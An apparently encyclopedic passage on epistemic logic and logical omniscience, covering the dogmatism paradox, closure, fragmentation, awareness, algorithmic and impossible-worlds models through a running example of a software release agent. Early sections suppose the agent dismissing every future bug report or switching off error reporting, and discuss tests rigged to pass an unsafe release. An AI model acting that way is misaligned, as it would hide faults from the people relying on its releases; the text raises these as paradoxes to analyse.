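Sorensen was answering a paradox that Saul Kripke presented in a lecture at Cambridge in 1972 and Gilbert Harman published the following year. The paradox applies to the release agent as follows.

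1. The agent knows that the release is safe.
2. It knows that if the release is safe, any evidence to the contrary is misleading, because such evidence supports a falsehood.
3. So it knows that any evidence that the release is unsafe is misleading.
4. An agent may disregard evidence that it knows to be misleading.
5. So it may disregard every future bug report.

Harman replied that new evidence can change what the agent knows. Today the agent may know that any bug report would be misleading. When a serious report arrives, the agent may no longer know that the release is safe, and then it doesn't know that the report is misleading either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates the point with Sorensen's example of a man who remembers leaving his car in the car park. He knows that if his reliable colleague Doug reports seeing a car just like his towed away,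 the report is misleading. But if Doug makes that report, the man should start to doubt that his car is there.

Kripke models can't represent this loss. In them, learning a fact only removes worlds, so an agent that knows A → B still knows it after learning A. *Iteration and Preservation*, an Oxford thesis, examines the general principle that anyone who knows P, and does not know that Q is false, still knows P after learning Q. The car owner seems to be a counterexample, because he doesn't know that Doug will say nothing, yet Doug's report can destroy his knowledge.

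Kripke objected that Harman's reply does not help with an agent that acts before the evidence arrives. If the release agent knows today that every future bug report would be misleading, it could switch off error reporting and never lose its knowledge. One answer uses I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that gathering evidence maximises expected value if it takes almost no time or other resources. Bob Beddor (2019) added that it is irrational to intend to do what one foresees will be irrational, and concluded that no one can rationally plan to avoid counterevidence. The answer is weaker when gathering evidence takes substantial resources, as a month of further testing would. Another common reply is that decisions should depend on the underlying probabilities and not on what the agent knows. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, considers this an overreaction.

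Weak evidence raises a further problem for Harman's reply. One failed test in ten thousand may leave the agent's knowledge intact, in which case the reply gives the agent no reason to take the failure into account. But an agent that discarded each such failure would never notice that it had seen fifty of them.

Sharon and Spectre, in *Dogmatism Repuzzled*, doubt that junk conditionals always count as knowledge. They use a case from John Hawthorne in which Jim reads in *The Times* that Manchester United won, which is true. He trusts *The Guardian* just as much, and he deduces that if *The Guardian* reports a different result, it is mistaken. He doesn't know that *The Guardian* has already printed the wrong result.

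On the junk-knowledge account, Jim knows this conditional but can't use it. Sharon and Spectre reply that he accepts it only because he falsely believes that *The Guardian* agrees with *The Times*. They compare him to someone who reads the right time from a stopped clock and so has a true, reasonable belief that isn't knowledge. If they are right, Jim doesn't know the conditional, even though he knows that United won and can deduce the conditional from that.

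### Is a perfect reasoner's knowledge closed?

Jim makes the deduction correctly, so his trouble isn't due to limited time or skill. The same is true of Dretske's zoo visitor, who knows that the animal is a zebra but, according to Dretske, doesn't know that it isn't a painted mule. If either verdict is right, even a reasoner that deduced every consequence of what it knows would not know all of those consequences.

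Robert Nozick reached the same conclusion from a general theory of knowledge. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), he held that someone knows P only if they would believe P if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. Suppose the release agent believes the release is safe because it passed good tests. If the release had been unsafe, the cause would probably have been an ordinary bug, which the tests would have caught, and the agent would not have believed the release was safe. So the agent can know that the release is safe. If the release is safe, it is not an unsafe release that someone rigged the tests to pass. But if someone had rigged the tests this way, the agent would still have believed that nobody had. By Nozick's conditions, the agent therefore does not know that no such rigging occurred.

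Probability gives this verdict some support. A rigged test suite is certain to pass, so a pass makes rigging more probable. If rigging of this kind has a prior probability of 0.001 and the tests pass 80% of the time, its probability after a pass is 0.001 / 0.8 = 0.00125. The pass is therefore evidence that the release is safe, but it also counts slightly against a consequence of the release being safe, which is that the tests are not rigged in this way.

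Hawthorne nevertheless defends closure for single premises, in the form that requires a competent deduction. He maintains that Jim does know his conditional, and that people deny this because they mistake useless knowledge for no knowledge. Williamson defends closure because deduction is a standard way to extend what we know, which it could hardly be if a correct deduction from known premises might not yield knowledge. Anyone who denies closure also has to say odd things, such as "the agent knows that the release is safe, but doesn't know that it isn't an unsafe release with rigged tests".

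Closure alone doesn't settle whether the agent knows that the release is safe. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, both sceptics and their opponents use the principle. A sceptic argues that the agent can't know that the tests aren't rigged, and so doesn't know that the release is safe. An opponent starts from the agent's knowledge that the release is safe and concludes that it also knows the tests aren't rigged in this way. Even a defender of closure can admit that this deduction doesn't check for tampering. To know that nobody rigged the tests, the agent needs some ground besides the fact that they passed.

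### Many premises

The earlier objection about accumulating risk also applies to closure for several premises. If a release has 100 components, each with an independent 0.99 chance of being sound, the chance that all are sound is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. An agent that accepts any claim with probability at least 0.99 would accept that each component is sound, but should not accept that they all are.

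If the conclusion of a valid argument is false, at least one of its premises is false, so the probability that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. If A and A → B each have probability 0.99, for example, B has a probability of at least 0.98. With 100 premises of probability 0.99, the guaranteed minimum is zero.

A lottery with 100 tickets and exactly one winner reaches this minimum. Each ticket has a 0.99 chance of losing, but the chance that they all lose is zero. In 1961 Henry Kyburg used such lotteries to show that two attractive rules conflict: that one may believe any claim that is probable enough, and that anyone who rationally believes two claims may also believe their conjunction. He kept the first rule and gave up the second.

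D. C. Makinson's preface paradox (1965) arises without a probability threshold. In the preface to his 1952 mathematics textbook, Raymond Wilder apologised for the book's errors. He had reason to believe each statement in the book, but because he was fallible, he also had reason to believe that at least one was false. These beliefs can't all be true. His caution was justified, since the 1982 reprint has three pages of corrections.

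Williamson can avoid the conflict for knowledge. On his theory, an agent's evidence is everything it knows, so each claim it knows has probability 1 on that evidence, and so does any conjunction of them. An author who knew every statement in a book could then come to know that they were all true. But authors can't always tell which of their statements they know, and neither can a release agent with a hundred components. The figure of 0.37 is therefore more useful for deciding whether to publish.

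### Three things an agent may not have verified

Suppose an agent relies on the conditional "if the tests pass, the release is safe" when it publishes a release. It may not have verified the conditional, perhaps because it never found out whether the tests cover the faults that matter. It may have good grounds for the conditional but not have checked whether this version passed, for example because it read the results for an earlier one. Or it may have checked both but not asked whether its grounds for the conditional still hold once the tests pass.

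A record that lists the conditional and its antecedent as "verified" can conceal this last omission, because the two checks may have happened at different times. In the rough draft example, the agent calculated 0.982 correctly and then read the test results correctly. The agent can find the omission by estimating, before the tests run, how likely the release is to be safe if they pass. For the draft, that probability is 0.1, so a pass would be a reason to inspect the test runner before publishing anything. Agents that search for proofs about their own actions face a related problem, since any conditional about an action they never take is true.

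## Is logical omniscience a harmless idealisation?

An idealisation is harmless when dropping it would barely change the answer, as is often the case when physicists ignore air resistance on a falling stone. No reasoner is close to logically omniscient, so defenders of the idealisation seldom claim that it is roughly true of anyone. They claim either that epistemic logic describes something other than the conclusions people have drawn, or that people do know every consequence of what they know and only appear not to.

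### How far real reasoners fall short

Propositional logic covers sentences built with "and", "or", "not" and "if". A truth table shows whether such a sentence is valid, using one row for each assignment of truth values to the simple sentences. It also shows whether a set of beliefs is consistent, meaning that all the beliefs are true in at least one row. With n simple sentences, the table has 2ⁿ rows.

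The philosopher Christopher Cherniak considered using a truth table to test whether 138 logically independent beliefs, far fewer than anyone has, are consistent. The table would have 2¹³⁸ rows, or about 3.5 × 10⁴¹. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ rows a second would take about 10¹⁶ years, roughly 800,000 times the age of the universe. If it checked each row in the time light takes to cross a proton, it would still need about 60 billion years, and adding one more independent belief would double that time.

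Other methods are often much faster than truth tables, but probably none is fast for every sentence. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, usually counts a method as fast if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length n, such as n². NP contains the problems, such as Sudoku, whose solutions a computer can check fast, even if it can't find them fast. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson 2011) includes satisfiability, the question of whether any row of a truth table makes a propositional sentence true, among the "NP-complete" problems, the hardest in NP. A fast method for one of them would yield fast methods for them all.

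A sentence is valid exactly when its denial is true in no row of its truth table. Deciding validity is therefore co-NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem formed by swapping the "yes" and "no" answers of a problem in NP. A fast method for deciding validity would also give a fast way to solve every problem in NP, and nearly all complexity theorists assume that no such method exists.

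How hard a tautology is to recognise also depends on the method. People see at once that 1,001 pigeons can't fit into 1,000 holes with at most one pigeon in each, and a long propositional tautology can express this fact. But researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponentially many steps to establish tautologies of this kind. Aaronson describes these algorithms as trying one arrangement of pigeons after another.

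First-order logic adds "all" and "some". In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is valid. A program that generates every proof in turn will eventually find a proof of any valid sentence. If the sentence isn't valid, the search never ends, and no program can calculate in every case how long to run the search before stopping it.

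In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, Kurt Gödel considered the easier question of whether a sentence has a proof of at most n symbols. A program can always answer this by trying every string of that length, but this takes about 2ⁿ steps. Aaronson remarks that for n = 1,000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the program finishes.

### Knowing how to compute an answer

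Aaronson argues that these limits affect what "knowing" means. When he wrote, the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1. The phrase "the first prime larger than 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1" describes exactly one larger prime, but nobody would accept that writing it down breaks the record. Aaronson's explanation is that a fast algorithm can produce the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 for any k, but nobody knows one that provably finds the next prime as efficiently.

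Aaronson applies the same idea to an example from Stalnaker. Most people can quickly confirm that 43 × 37 = 1591 but would struggle to find the prime factors of 1591. The two answers contain the same information, so it is hard to say whether these people know the factors. He suggests that knowing an answer often means knowing a reasonably fast method for answering a whole family of questions. The school method multiplies two n-digit numbers in about n² steps, whereas the fastest known method for factoring an n-digit number takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps. On this view, someone can know how to multiply without knowing how to factor.

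Knowledge of methods can be closed without leading to omniscience. In 1965 Alan Cobham listed axioms for the functions that a computer can calculate efficiently. Addition and multiplication are included, and if f and g are efficiently computable, so is f(g(x)). A program may also repeat an efficient step a limited number of times, provided that the results don't grow too long. Every function obtained from these axioms is computable in polynomial time. So an agent can combine the methods it knows in every permitted way and still have no fast method for most problems, whereas an agent that combines known sentences in every way ends up with every theorem.

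Aaronson raises several objections to his own proposal. One is that a single question belongs to many families. "Is 432,150 composite?" belongs to the family of such questions about large numbers in general, which people find very hard, and to the family about large numbers ending in 0, which they find trivial. Whether someone knows the answer then depends on whether they notice the 0. Another objection is that complexity theory counts any fixed number of steps as efficient, however large. Perfect play in chess on an n × n board takes exponential time as n grows, but on the ordinary board it takes a fixed number of steps, perhaps 10⁶⁰. Aaronson concludes that complexity theory hasn't come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, except in the limiting case where questions can be arbitrarily long.

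### Implicit knowledge and commitment

One defence of the standard logic is that it describes implicit knowledge, meaning whatever follows from an agent's information, whether or not the agent has worked it out. In 1984 the computer scientist Hector Levesque gave explicit and implicit belief separate symbols in a single logic. Implicit knowledge is a useful notion. For example, if a company's records list each employee's department and each department's building, those records determine who works in which building, even if nobody has compiled that list. The company can produce the list from the records without a new survey.

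The logic can also describe commitments. Suppose an engineer certifies that a program checks every input and that no checked input can crash it. She is committed to the claim that no input can crash it. If one does, she can't excuse herself by saying she never drew that conclusion. Closure is the right property here because people are answerable for what follows from their assertions, including consequences they missed.

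Hintikka's defence of his 1962 system belongs to this family, since it appeals to arguments that a person would accept. Jago explains how the defence becomes circular. Some sentences are too long for anyone to parse, and some logicians reject steps that Hintikka's logic allows, so there are consequences that no argument would persuade these people to accept. To cover such cases, Hintikka would have to drop the condition that the person would accept the argument, and require only that a logical proof exists. He would then be explaining why people "know" the consequences of what they know only by saying that they are consequences.

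This is a serious objection to a theory of knowledge, but a less serious one to a theory of commitment, since people can unsurprisingly be committed to whatever follows from their claims. But a theory read this way no longer predicts what anyone will say or do. Moshe Vardi, whom Jago cites, observed that even if this reading is justified, we still need a logic of explicit knowledge.

### Stalnaker's defence

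Stalnaker defends the bolder claim that logical omniscience holds for ordinary belief and knowledge. On his account, to believe P is to be in a state that, under optimal conditions, you would be in only if P were true, and because P or something that entails it was true. Similarly, the needle of a working fuel gauge points to the middle only if the tank is half full. Since a half-full tank is not empty, the needle's position carries that information too. If beliefs work like this, what someone believes is a set of possible worlds, and closure follows from the nature of belief.

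Every necessary truth is true in all worlds, so on this view there is only one necessary proposition and everyone believes it. Stalnaker therefore has to explain why people seem not to know so many necessary truths, and he answers that they don't know which proposition a sentence expresses. Schwarz's 2026 blog post *Logical omniscience* gives an everyday example. A man walking in a T-shirt is sure it is warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, but says he doesn't know whether it is warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The two temperatures are the same, so he is unsure about the Fahrenheit scale rather than the weather. Similarly, someone who doesn't know what "dodecahedron" means might say they don't know whether a dodecahedron has 12 faces.

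Stalnaker saw that ignorance of words can't be the whole explanation. A logic student may know that each axiom of a system expresses a truth and that the system's rules preserve truth. It follows that every theorem expresses a truth. If the student's knowledge is closed, she knows this about every theorem, including those she wouldn't recognise as theorems in an exam.

Stalnaker's second idea is that a person can have several separate belief states, or fragments, which guide behaviour in different situations. For example, David Lewis reported that he used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railroad ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs can't all be true, but at first he didn't use all three together. When he did, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

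A software agent can be fragmented in the same way. Suppose it consults its documentation when planning a release and its test log when reporting results, but never both together. In terms of the four worlds from the release example:

| Fragment | What the fragment contains | Worlds left open |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | If the tests pass, the release is safe | w1, w3, w4 |
| Test log | The tests pass | w1, w2 |
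| The two combined | Both claims | w1 |

One fragment leaves open w4 and the other leaves open w2. The release is unsafe in both worlds, so the agent doesn't know from either fragment alone that the release is safe. Combining the fragments leaves only w1, where it is safe. *In Defence of Logical Omniscience*, a University of Tartu thesis, defends this view, on which deductive reasoning consists in integrating previously separate dispositions to act.

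### Omniscience inside a fragment

Bjerring and Tang (2023), in *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience*, argue that this strategy fails even if minds are fragmented and mathematical knowledge is about words. A fragment is still a set of possible worlds, so it is closed under entailment. If a single fragment contains the information that certain premise sentences are true and the rules needed to derive a conclusion from them, then each line of the derivation is true in every world the fragment leaves open. The agent therefore knows the conclusion in that fragment, however long the derivation.

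Bjerring and Tang call this local omniscience. Just two premises and the rules for "not" and "if" are enough to generate conclusions too complicated for anyone to recognise.

Stalnaker's supporters could reply that no fragment contains both the premises and the rules. But then an agent might accept "Rome is hot" and "if Rome is hot, there are many fountains in Rome" without concluding that it has many fountains, and the theory couldn't predict whether the agent would draw that conclusion. The philosopher Zeynep Soysal makes the related point that chess players don't forget the rules or the position on the board while playing, so they can have all of this in one belief state and still miss the winning move.

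Another reply is that someone can know a general rule without recognising a particular case of it. A student may know that every sentence of the form A → (B → A) is true, but fail to spot that form in a long formula. Bjerring and Tang answer that people usually miss such cases because they haven't grasped a sentence's logical form, whereas by assumption this agent understands every premise. The reply is even harder to defend on the possible-worlds account, which implies that everyone already knows whether a string of symbols has a certain form, because that doesn't vary from world to world.

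Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed fragmentation into a theory of decisions, but Bjerring and Tang argue that this theory has the same fault. Elga and Rayo describe two people trying to complete the word "_ _ _ _ M T". Both know how to spell "dreamt", but only one thinks of it. The other could immediately answer "Is 'dreamt' an English word ending in MT?" Elga and Rayo therefore assign each situation a probability function that represents the information an agent can use there. They require competent agents to respect obvious entailments between sentences the agents are attending to, but not every entailment.

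The difficulty is that obvious steps can be chained indefinitely. S₁ and S₂ obviously entail "both S₁ and S₂", which together with S₂ obviously entails "S₂, and both S₁ and S₂". If an agent knows the rule for "and" and is attending to S₁ and S₂, its probabilities must respect the first step, then the second and every later one. Elga and Rayo could reply that the agent stops attending at some point, but Bjerring and Tang ask what would make it stop, since the longer sentences contain only parts the agent is already attending to.

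### Failures of access

Fragments may be inadequate because they are still belief states, whereas people are limited by how they process the information in those states. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* accepts Bjerring and Tang's objection and proposes an alternative along these lines. It describes a machine that takes two formulas and manipulates the first according to a rule of logic. If the machine turns the first formula into the second within a time limit, it reports an entailment. Otherwise it stops. The machine can detect that s₁ entails s₂ and that s₂ entails s₃, yet run out of time when given s₁ and s₃. A belief state closed under entailment can't reproduce this behaviour.

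The article also reanalyses Lewis's street example. If one fragment contained "Nassau Street runs east–west" and "the railroad is parallel to it", it would also contain "the railroad doesn't run north–south". Lewis would then have been disposed, in some situations, to deny that the railroad ran north–south. But he may never have had that disposition, perhaps because he hadn't done the reasoning. On this account, he had the information but no access to it. Having access means being able to make some behaviour depend on the information under given conditions, including a given amount of time.

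Schwarz reaches a similar diagnosis from two examples. In the first, he makes a chess move that allows his opponent to checkmate him in two moves. Someone could explain his mistake step by step: the opponent moves the bishop here, he has two possible replies, and each allows checkmate. He already knew that the bishop could move there and that these were his only replies, so the explanation only helps him draw a conclusion from information he already had.

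In the second example, he explains to his 10-year-old daughter why a number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. Take a two-digit number with digits a and b:

10a + b = 9a + (a + b)

Since 9a is always divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. For example, 57 is 45 + 12, and both parts are divisible by 3. Schwarz writes that his daughter could not have said at any point that she didn't know the fact he had just mentioned. She knew what a two-digit number means and that 9a is divisible by 3. She also knew what all the words meant, so ignorance of language doesn't explain why the rule was new to her.

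Schwarz concludes that these are failures of access rather than ignorance. He therefore rejects the idea that when he made the bad move, he gave some credence to an impossible world where the move was safe. He finds no plausible account of what would make it safe there, because he didn't doubt that the opponent could move the bishop or that its move would be a threat. The fragmentation models he knows of are also too simple. A typical player can combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result but can't combine seven or eight, and dividing the facts among fragments doesn't explain why the number matters.

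The machine with a time limit does explain it, at least in outline, since more facts take more steps. But the machine manipulates formulas, and Schwarz wants a model that doesn't assume people store information as sentences. He thinks retrieval can fail for many reasons, such as poor indexing or information stored in the wrong format, and doubts that any simple, systematic model covers them all.

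"Access" also covers failures that take very different amounts of work to fix, such as a chess player overlooking a checkmate in two moves and a computer being unable to factor a 600-digit number. A ten-second explanation would fix the first, but no one can currently fix the second. To distinguish them, a theory of access has to measure the computation required, which again raises Aaronson's question of which methods an agent has and how fast they are.

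### When the idealisation is harmless

The idealisation is harmless when we are asking what an agent's evidence leaves open. If a logically omniscient agent with the same evidence would not know that a release is safe, no real agent can know it from that evidence either. The second release agent, for example, can't rule out w2 without more evidence about its tests, however hard it thinks. Computer scientists can likewise use the logic to show that a machine in a network can't know whether its last message arrived, because everything it has received so far is compatible with the message being lost.

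If the logic implies that an agent knows something, that result needs more care, because a real agent may still have to work it out. The difference between the ideal agent and the real one is negligible when the conclusion is one or two easy steps away, as when an agent has just read both "the tests pass" and "if the tests pass, the release is safe". It matters when the derivation is long, or when nobody knows how to find it.

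Assuming logical omniscience is harmless in some parts of cryptography but not in others. It is harmless for the one-time pad, which encrypts a message with a secret random key that is as long as the message and never reused. An eavesdropper who sees only the encrypted text can't rule out any message of that length, so even a logically omniscient one learns nothing about the content. Assuming that the eavesdropper is omniscient is cautious here, because a system that is safe from a perfect reasoner is safe from everyone else.

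In RSA, a public-key encryption system, the public key includes the product of two large secret primes. A logically omniscient eavesdropper would already know the factors, so RSA would offer no protection against them. In practice, RSA protects messages because factoring the product takes too long.

The idealisation also leaves out what people gain by thinking. If one reviewer has an hour to study a program's source code and another has a month, the extra time has no value in the standard model.

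## How can knowledge be modelled so that it is not closed under logic?

Suppose a release agent knows that the tests pass (A) and that if the tests pass, the release is safe (A → B), but it hasn't yet concluded that the release is safe (B). A Kripke model can't describe this agent, because in such a model an agent knows, by definition, whatever is true in every world compatible with its knowledge. A and A → B are true in all of those worlds, so B is too, and the agent therefore knows B.

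The proof of the distribution axiom assumes that B is true in every world where A and A → B are true, and that an agent knows whatever is true in all its open worlds. Logicians have developed several kinds of model that drop one of these assumptions. In the table, X stands for any sentence.

| Account | KX is true when | Why the agent doesn't know B |
|---|---|---|
| List of sentences | X is on the agent's list | B is not on the list |
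| Neighbourhoods | The set of worlds where X is true is on the agent's list of sets | The set for B is not on the list |
| Awareness | X is true in every open world and the agent is aware of X | The agent is not aware of B |
| Algorithmic knowledge | The agent's algorithm answers "Yes" when asked about X | The algorithm answers "?" |
| Impossible worlds | X is true in every open world, possible or impossible | B is not true in some impossible world that is open |

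Impossible worlds drop the first assumption, and the other four accounts drop the second.

### Lists of sentences and lists of sets

In the simplest account, the agent's knowledge at each world is a list of sentences. The release agent's list contains A and A → B but not B, so distribution fails. Necessitation, the rule that the agent knows every theorem, fails too, because a theorem need not be on the list. But as Halpern and Pucella point out, a modeller has to know everything the agent knows before writing the list, so the model can't help anyone find that out.

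Kurt Konolige's 1986 version generates the list from a base set of sentences by adding whatever the agent can derive from them with a fixed, possibly incomplete, set of rules. If the base is A and A → B, then B is on the list from the start if the rules include detachment, and never gets onto it if they don't. The model therefore suits an agent that can't detach, but not one that can and hasn't yet done so.

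Neighbourhood semantics, which Richard Montague and Dana Scott developed independently around 1970, gives the agent a list of sets of worlds instead of a list of sentences. In the four-world model, A is true in {w1, w2}, A → B in {w1, w3, w4} and B in {w1, w3}. If the agent's list contains the first two sets but not the third, the agent knows A and A → B without knowing B.

This account can't distinguish sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds, so knowledge is still closed under logical equivalence. Tautologies are true in all worlds, so an agent that knows "the tests pass or they don't" knows every tautology, however long.

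The basic definition also permits some very strange agents, which a modeller can exclude with two further rules:

1. If a set is on the list, so is every larger set that contains it. Knowledge is then closed under valid implication.
2. If two sets are on the list, so is their overlap. Knowledge is then closed under conjunction.

With both rules, the release agent knows B. The second rule adds {w1}, the overlap of the sets for A and A → B, and the first rule then adds {w1, w3}, the set for B, because it contains {w1}. With only the second rule, the agent knows "the tests pass and the release is safe" but not "the release is safe". Most people would rather keep the first rule, as two models from earlier sections do. One counts a claim as known when its probability is at least 90%. In the other, Stalnaker's fragmented mind, an agent knows whatever is true in all the open worlds of at least one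 fragment.

### Awareness

In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern kept the Kripke model and added a set of sentences that the agent is aware of. An agent implicitly knows a sentence if it is true in all the agent's open worlds, and explicitly knows it if the agent is also aware of it. The release agent implicitly knows B, because B is true in w1, but it doesn't explicitly know B if B is missing from its awareness set. Necessitation also fails for explicit knowledge, since the agent may be unaware of a theorem.

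If "awareness" means having the relevant concepts, an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of each of the sentence's simple parts. Halpern and Pucella note that all the standard models of unawareness in economics work roughly like this. This reading fits William III, who had no concept of nuclear war, but it can't describe the release agent, because any agent aware of "if the tests pass, the release is safe" is also aware of "the release is safe", and so explicitly knows it.

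For B to remain unknown, the awareness set must contain the conditional but not B. Awareness then has to mean something closer to having worked a sentence out. Fagin and Halpern's definition allows this, but the modeller must specify which sentences the agent has worked out, which is nearly the same as listing what it knows.

Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, identify another fault in the definition. They imagine two students in a geometry exam who have to say whether an angle is 30 degrees. Both have learned the theorems they need, so both implicitly know the answer. But one student isn't thinking of the theorem about exterior angles, so she never works out that this angle and another add up to 60 degrees, which is an intermediate step. On Fagin and Halpern's definition she still explicitly knows the answer, because she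 is aware of the sentence in the question.

To fix this, Kubono and Tojo treat two worlds as indistinguishable to an agent if they differ only in matters it is unaware of. An agent explicitly knows a sentence only if it is aware of the sentence and the sentence is true in every world reachable by a chain of these indistinguishability links and the ordinary links to open worlds. Suppose a release agent is aware of B but no longer aware of A. It can't distinguish w1, where the tests pass, from w3, which differs only in that they fail. w4 is open from w3, and the release is unsafe in w4. So the agent doesn't explicitly know B, although it does by the 1988 definition.

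The remedy doesn't help with an agent that explicitly knows both A and A → B. The agent is aware of every part of A → B, including B, and B is true in every reachable world because A and A → B are. The agent therefore explicitly knows B under the new definition. Kubono and Tojo expressly set aside the related case of a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate.

The logics of ignorance that Kubyshkina and Petrolo published in 2026 have the same limit. Kubyshkina and Petrolo restate omniscience as the principle that an agent who isn't ignorant of a claim isn't ignorant of any of its consequences. This principle fails even in ordinary Kripke models. No one is ignorant of whether "it is raining and it isn't" is true, because it is plainly false. This contradiction entails every sentence, including "the release is safe", but people can still be ignorant of whether the release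 is safe, so the principle's failure has nothing to do with limited reasoning.

Adding topics to the models lets them represent ignorance of tautologies as well. But in Kubyshkina and Petrolo's logic of "ignorance whether", an agent that knows A and A → B, and grasps their topics, is still not ignorant whether B. These recent logics represent an agent's lack of a concept better than the older ones did, but they do not represent its failure to draw an inference.

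### Algorithmic knowledge

In 1994 Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi proposed defining an agent's knowledge by an algorithm the agent uses. The algorithm takes a sentence and the agent's current state, and answers "Yes", "No" or "?". The agent knows the sentence if the answer is "Yes". If the release agent's algorithm only looks sentences up in its records, it answers "Yes" to A and to A → B, but "?" to B. A slightly better algorithm that also checks whether a sentence follows from the records by one application of modus ponens would answer "Yes" to B.

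Since this definition doesn't mention open worlds, neither distribution nor necessitation follows from it. A modeller can still require the algorithm to be sound, meaning that it answers "Yes" only to sentences true in all the open worlds and "No" only to sentences false in at least one. When w1 is the only open world, a sound algorithm can answer "Yes" or "?" to B, but not "No". Without the soundness requirement, an algorithm that answers "Yes" to everything would count as knowing everything.

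Algorithmic knowledge works well for analysing security. In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described a model of an attacker that has become standard. The attacker can split messages into parts and decrypt them with any key it has, but can't break the encryption. Halpern and Pucella represent this attacker by an algorithm that tries to derive a given message from those the attacker has intercepted. To check whether the attacker has the contents of an encrypted message, the algorithm returns "Yes" if the attacker has intercepted both the message and the key, but not if the attacker has no way of getting the key.

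The drawback is that the modeller must choose a particular algorithm. "Alice knows that this number is prime" then means that one particular test finds it prime. Sometimes nobody knows which algorithm to choose. In another of Halpern and Pucella's examples, Alice wonders whether Eve, an eavesdropper, has decrypted a message, but doesn't know how Eve would try to do it. An awareness model is more convenient here because Alice can consider some worlds where Eve is aware of the message and others where she isn't, and assign probabilities to them.

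### Impossible worlds

Hintikka's 1975 solution lets agents consider logically impossible worlds, where the usual rules for "and", "not" and "if" can fail. The definition of knowledge stays the same. In the simplest version, each impossible world has a list of the sentences that are true in it.

Let w5 be an impossible world whose list contains A and A → B but not B. If w1 and w5 are both open, the release agent knows A and A → B, because they are true in both worlds, but it does not know B, because B is not true in w5. The proof of distribution fails because a true conditional with a true antecedent does not guarantee a true consequent in an impossible world. Necessitation fails because "valid" still means true in every possible world, and a valid sentence may be missing from an impossible world's list.

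Impossible worlds can represent uncertainty about mathematics as uncertainty about which world is actual. Suppose Alice doesn't know whether a large number n is prime. It seems natural to say that she considers two worlds, one where n is prime and one where it isn't, and one of these must be impossible. If n is prime, an awareness model can instead use a single world where n is prime and Alice is unaware of the sentence "n is prime". But then, as Halpern and Pucella observe, she fails to know that n is prime only because she can't compute it, not because she considers it possible that n isn't prime.

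The difficulty is choosing the impossible worlds. Philosophers have argued at length about what such worlds are, but Halpern and Pucella found little work on how to construct them for a given problem. Hintikka used Veikko Rantala's "urn models", which treat "all" and "some" as draws from an urn whose contents may change between draws. A sentence that contradicts itself only over a long series of draws can then look consistent to someone who makes just a few. But urn models keep the ordinary rules for "and", "not" and "if", so none could serve as w5.

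### When the accounts are equivalent

Lists of sentences, awareness, algorithms and impossible worlds can all represent the same states of knowledge, provided that the agent need not consider any genuinely possible world. Halpern and Pucella review the proof, which is short. To describe an agent that knows exactly A and A → B:

1. Put just those two sentences on its list.
2. Or give it an algorithm that answers "Yes" to just those two.
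3. Or make it aware of just those two and leave no worlds open. Every sentence is then true in all its open worlds, because there are none, so it knows whatever it is aware of.
4. Or leave one impossible world open, where just those two sentences are true.

The same method works for any finite list of sentences, including an empty list or a pair of contradictory sentences. As a result, the only valid sentences are those that are tautologies when "the agent knows A", "the agent knows B" and so on count as unrelated simple sentences. No law of knowledge is valid, not even the principle that whatever an agent knows is true.

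The equivalence fails if at least one genuinely possible world must be open. In awareness and impossible-worlds models, everything the agent knows must then be true together in that world, so the agent can no longer know A, A → B and "the release is unsafe" all at once. It can still know the first two without knowing B. List and algorithm models have no such restriction, because they define knowledge without reference to which worlds are open.

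Impossible-worlds models and awareness models also differ on whether an agent that knows that it knows A must know A. In an impossible-worlds model, it must. "The agent knows A" is true in the possible world that is open, which means that A is true in all the open worlds, so the agent knows A. In an awareness model, the agent may be aware of A in the open world but not in the actual one, and it then knows that it knows A without knowing A. The difference disappears if the actual world must be open, and the only law of knowledge in either model is then that whatever is known is true.

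They also differ when probabilities are added. A sentence's probability is the total probability of the open worlds where it is true. In an awareness model where the release agent's only open world is w1, B has probability 1 even though the agent is unaware of B. The awareness model therefore limits what the agent knows but still gives it the probabilities of a perfect reasoner.

In the impossible-worlds model, let w1 have probability 0.7 and w5 have 0.3. Then A and A → B each have probability 1, but B has only 0.7. If B's denial, "the release is unsafe", is not true in w5 either, it has probability 0, and the two probabilities add up to 0.7 instead of 1. With other impossible worlds, they could add up to more than 1. Halpern and Pucella show that the only constraint left on the probabilities themselves is that each must lie between 0 and 1. This freedom is useful for describing how confident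 a limited reasoner is, though it would be a defect in a theory of objective chance.

### Agents that miss the obvious

Models flexible enough to describe the release agent also describe agents that hardly reason at all. *Logical omniscience vs. logical ignorance* calls agents "complete idiots" if they can't draw even the most elementary inferences, and argues that many researchers keep using the standard logic because the alternatives permit such agents. There is also no accepted test for which inferences are too obvious to miss. For example, the length of the shortest proof depends on the proof system, and some theorems that use only parts of their premises are still far from obvious.

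Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, presents the difficulty as a paradox. Rational agents seem to know the trivial consequences of what they know. But an agent that knew every trivial consequence of its knowledge would, step by step, be logically omniscient, so an agent that isn't omniscient must miss one somewhere. Jago calls this an epistemic oversight and argues that we can't identify one without treating the agent as irrational.

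In Jago's view, an agent can know a conclusion without having thought about it. People who make plans for next week know that aliens won't abduct them before then, though few have considered it. Jago's test for such implicit belief is whether a sincere and attentive agent would say yes if asked, though he admits the test is fallible. A release agent that would immediately say yes when asked whether the release is safe passes this test for B, even if it has never drawn the conclusion.

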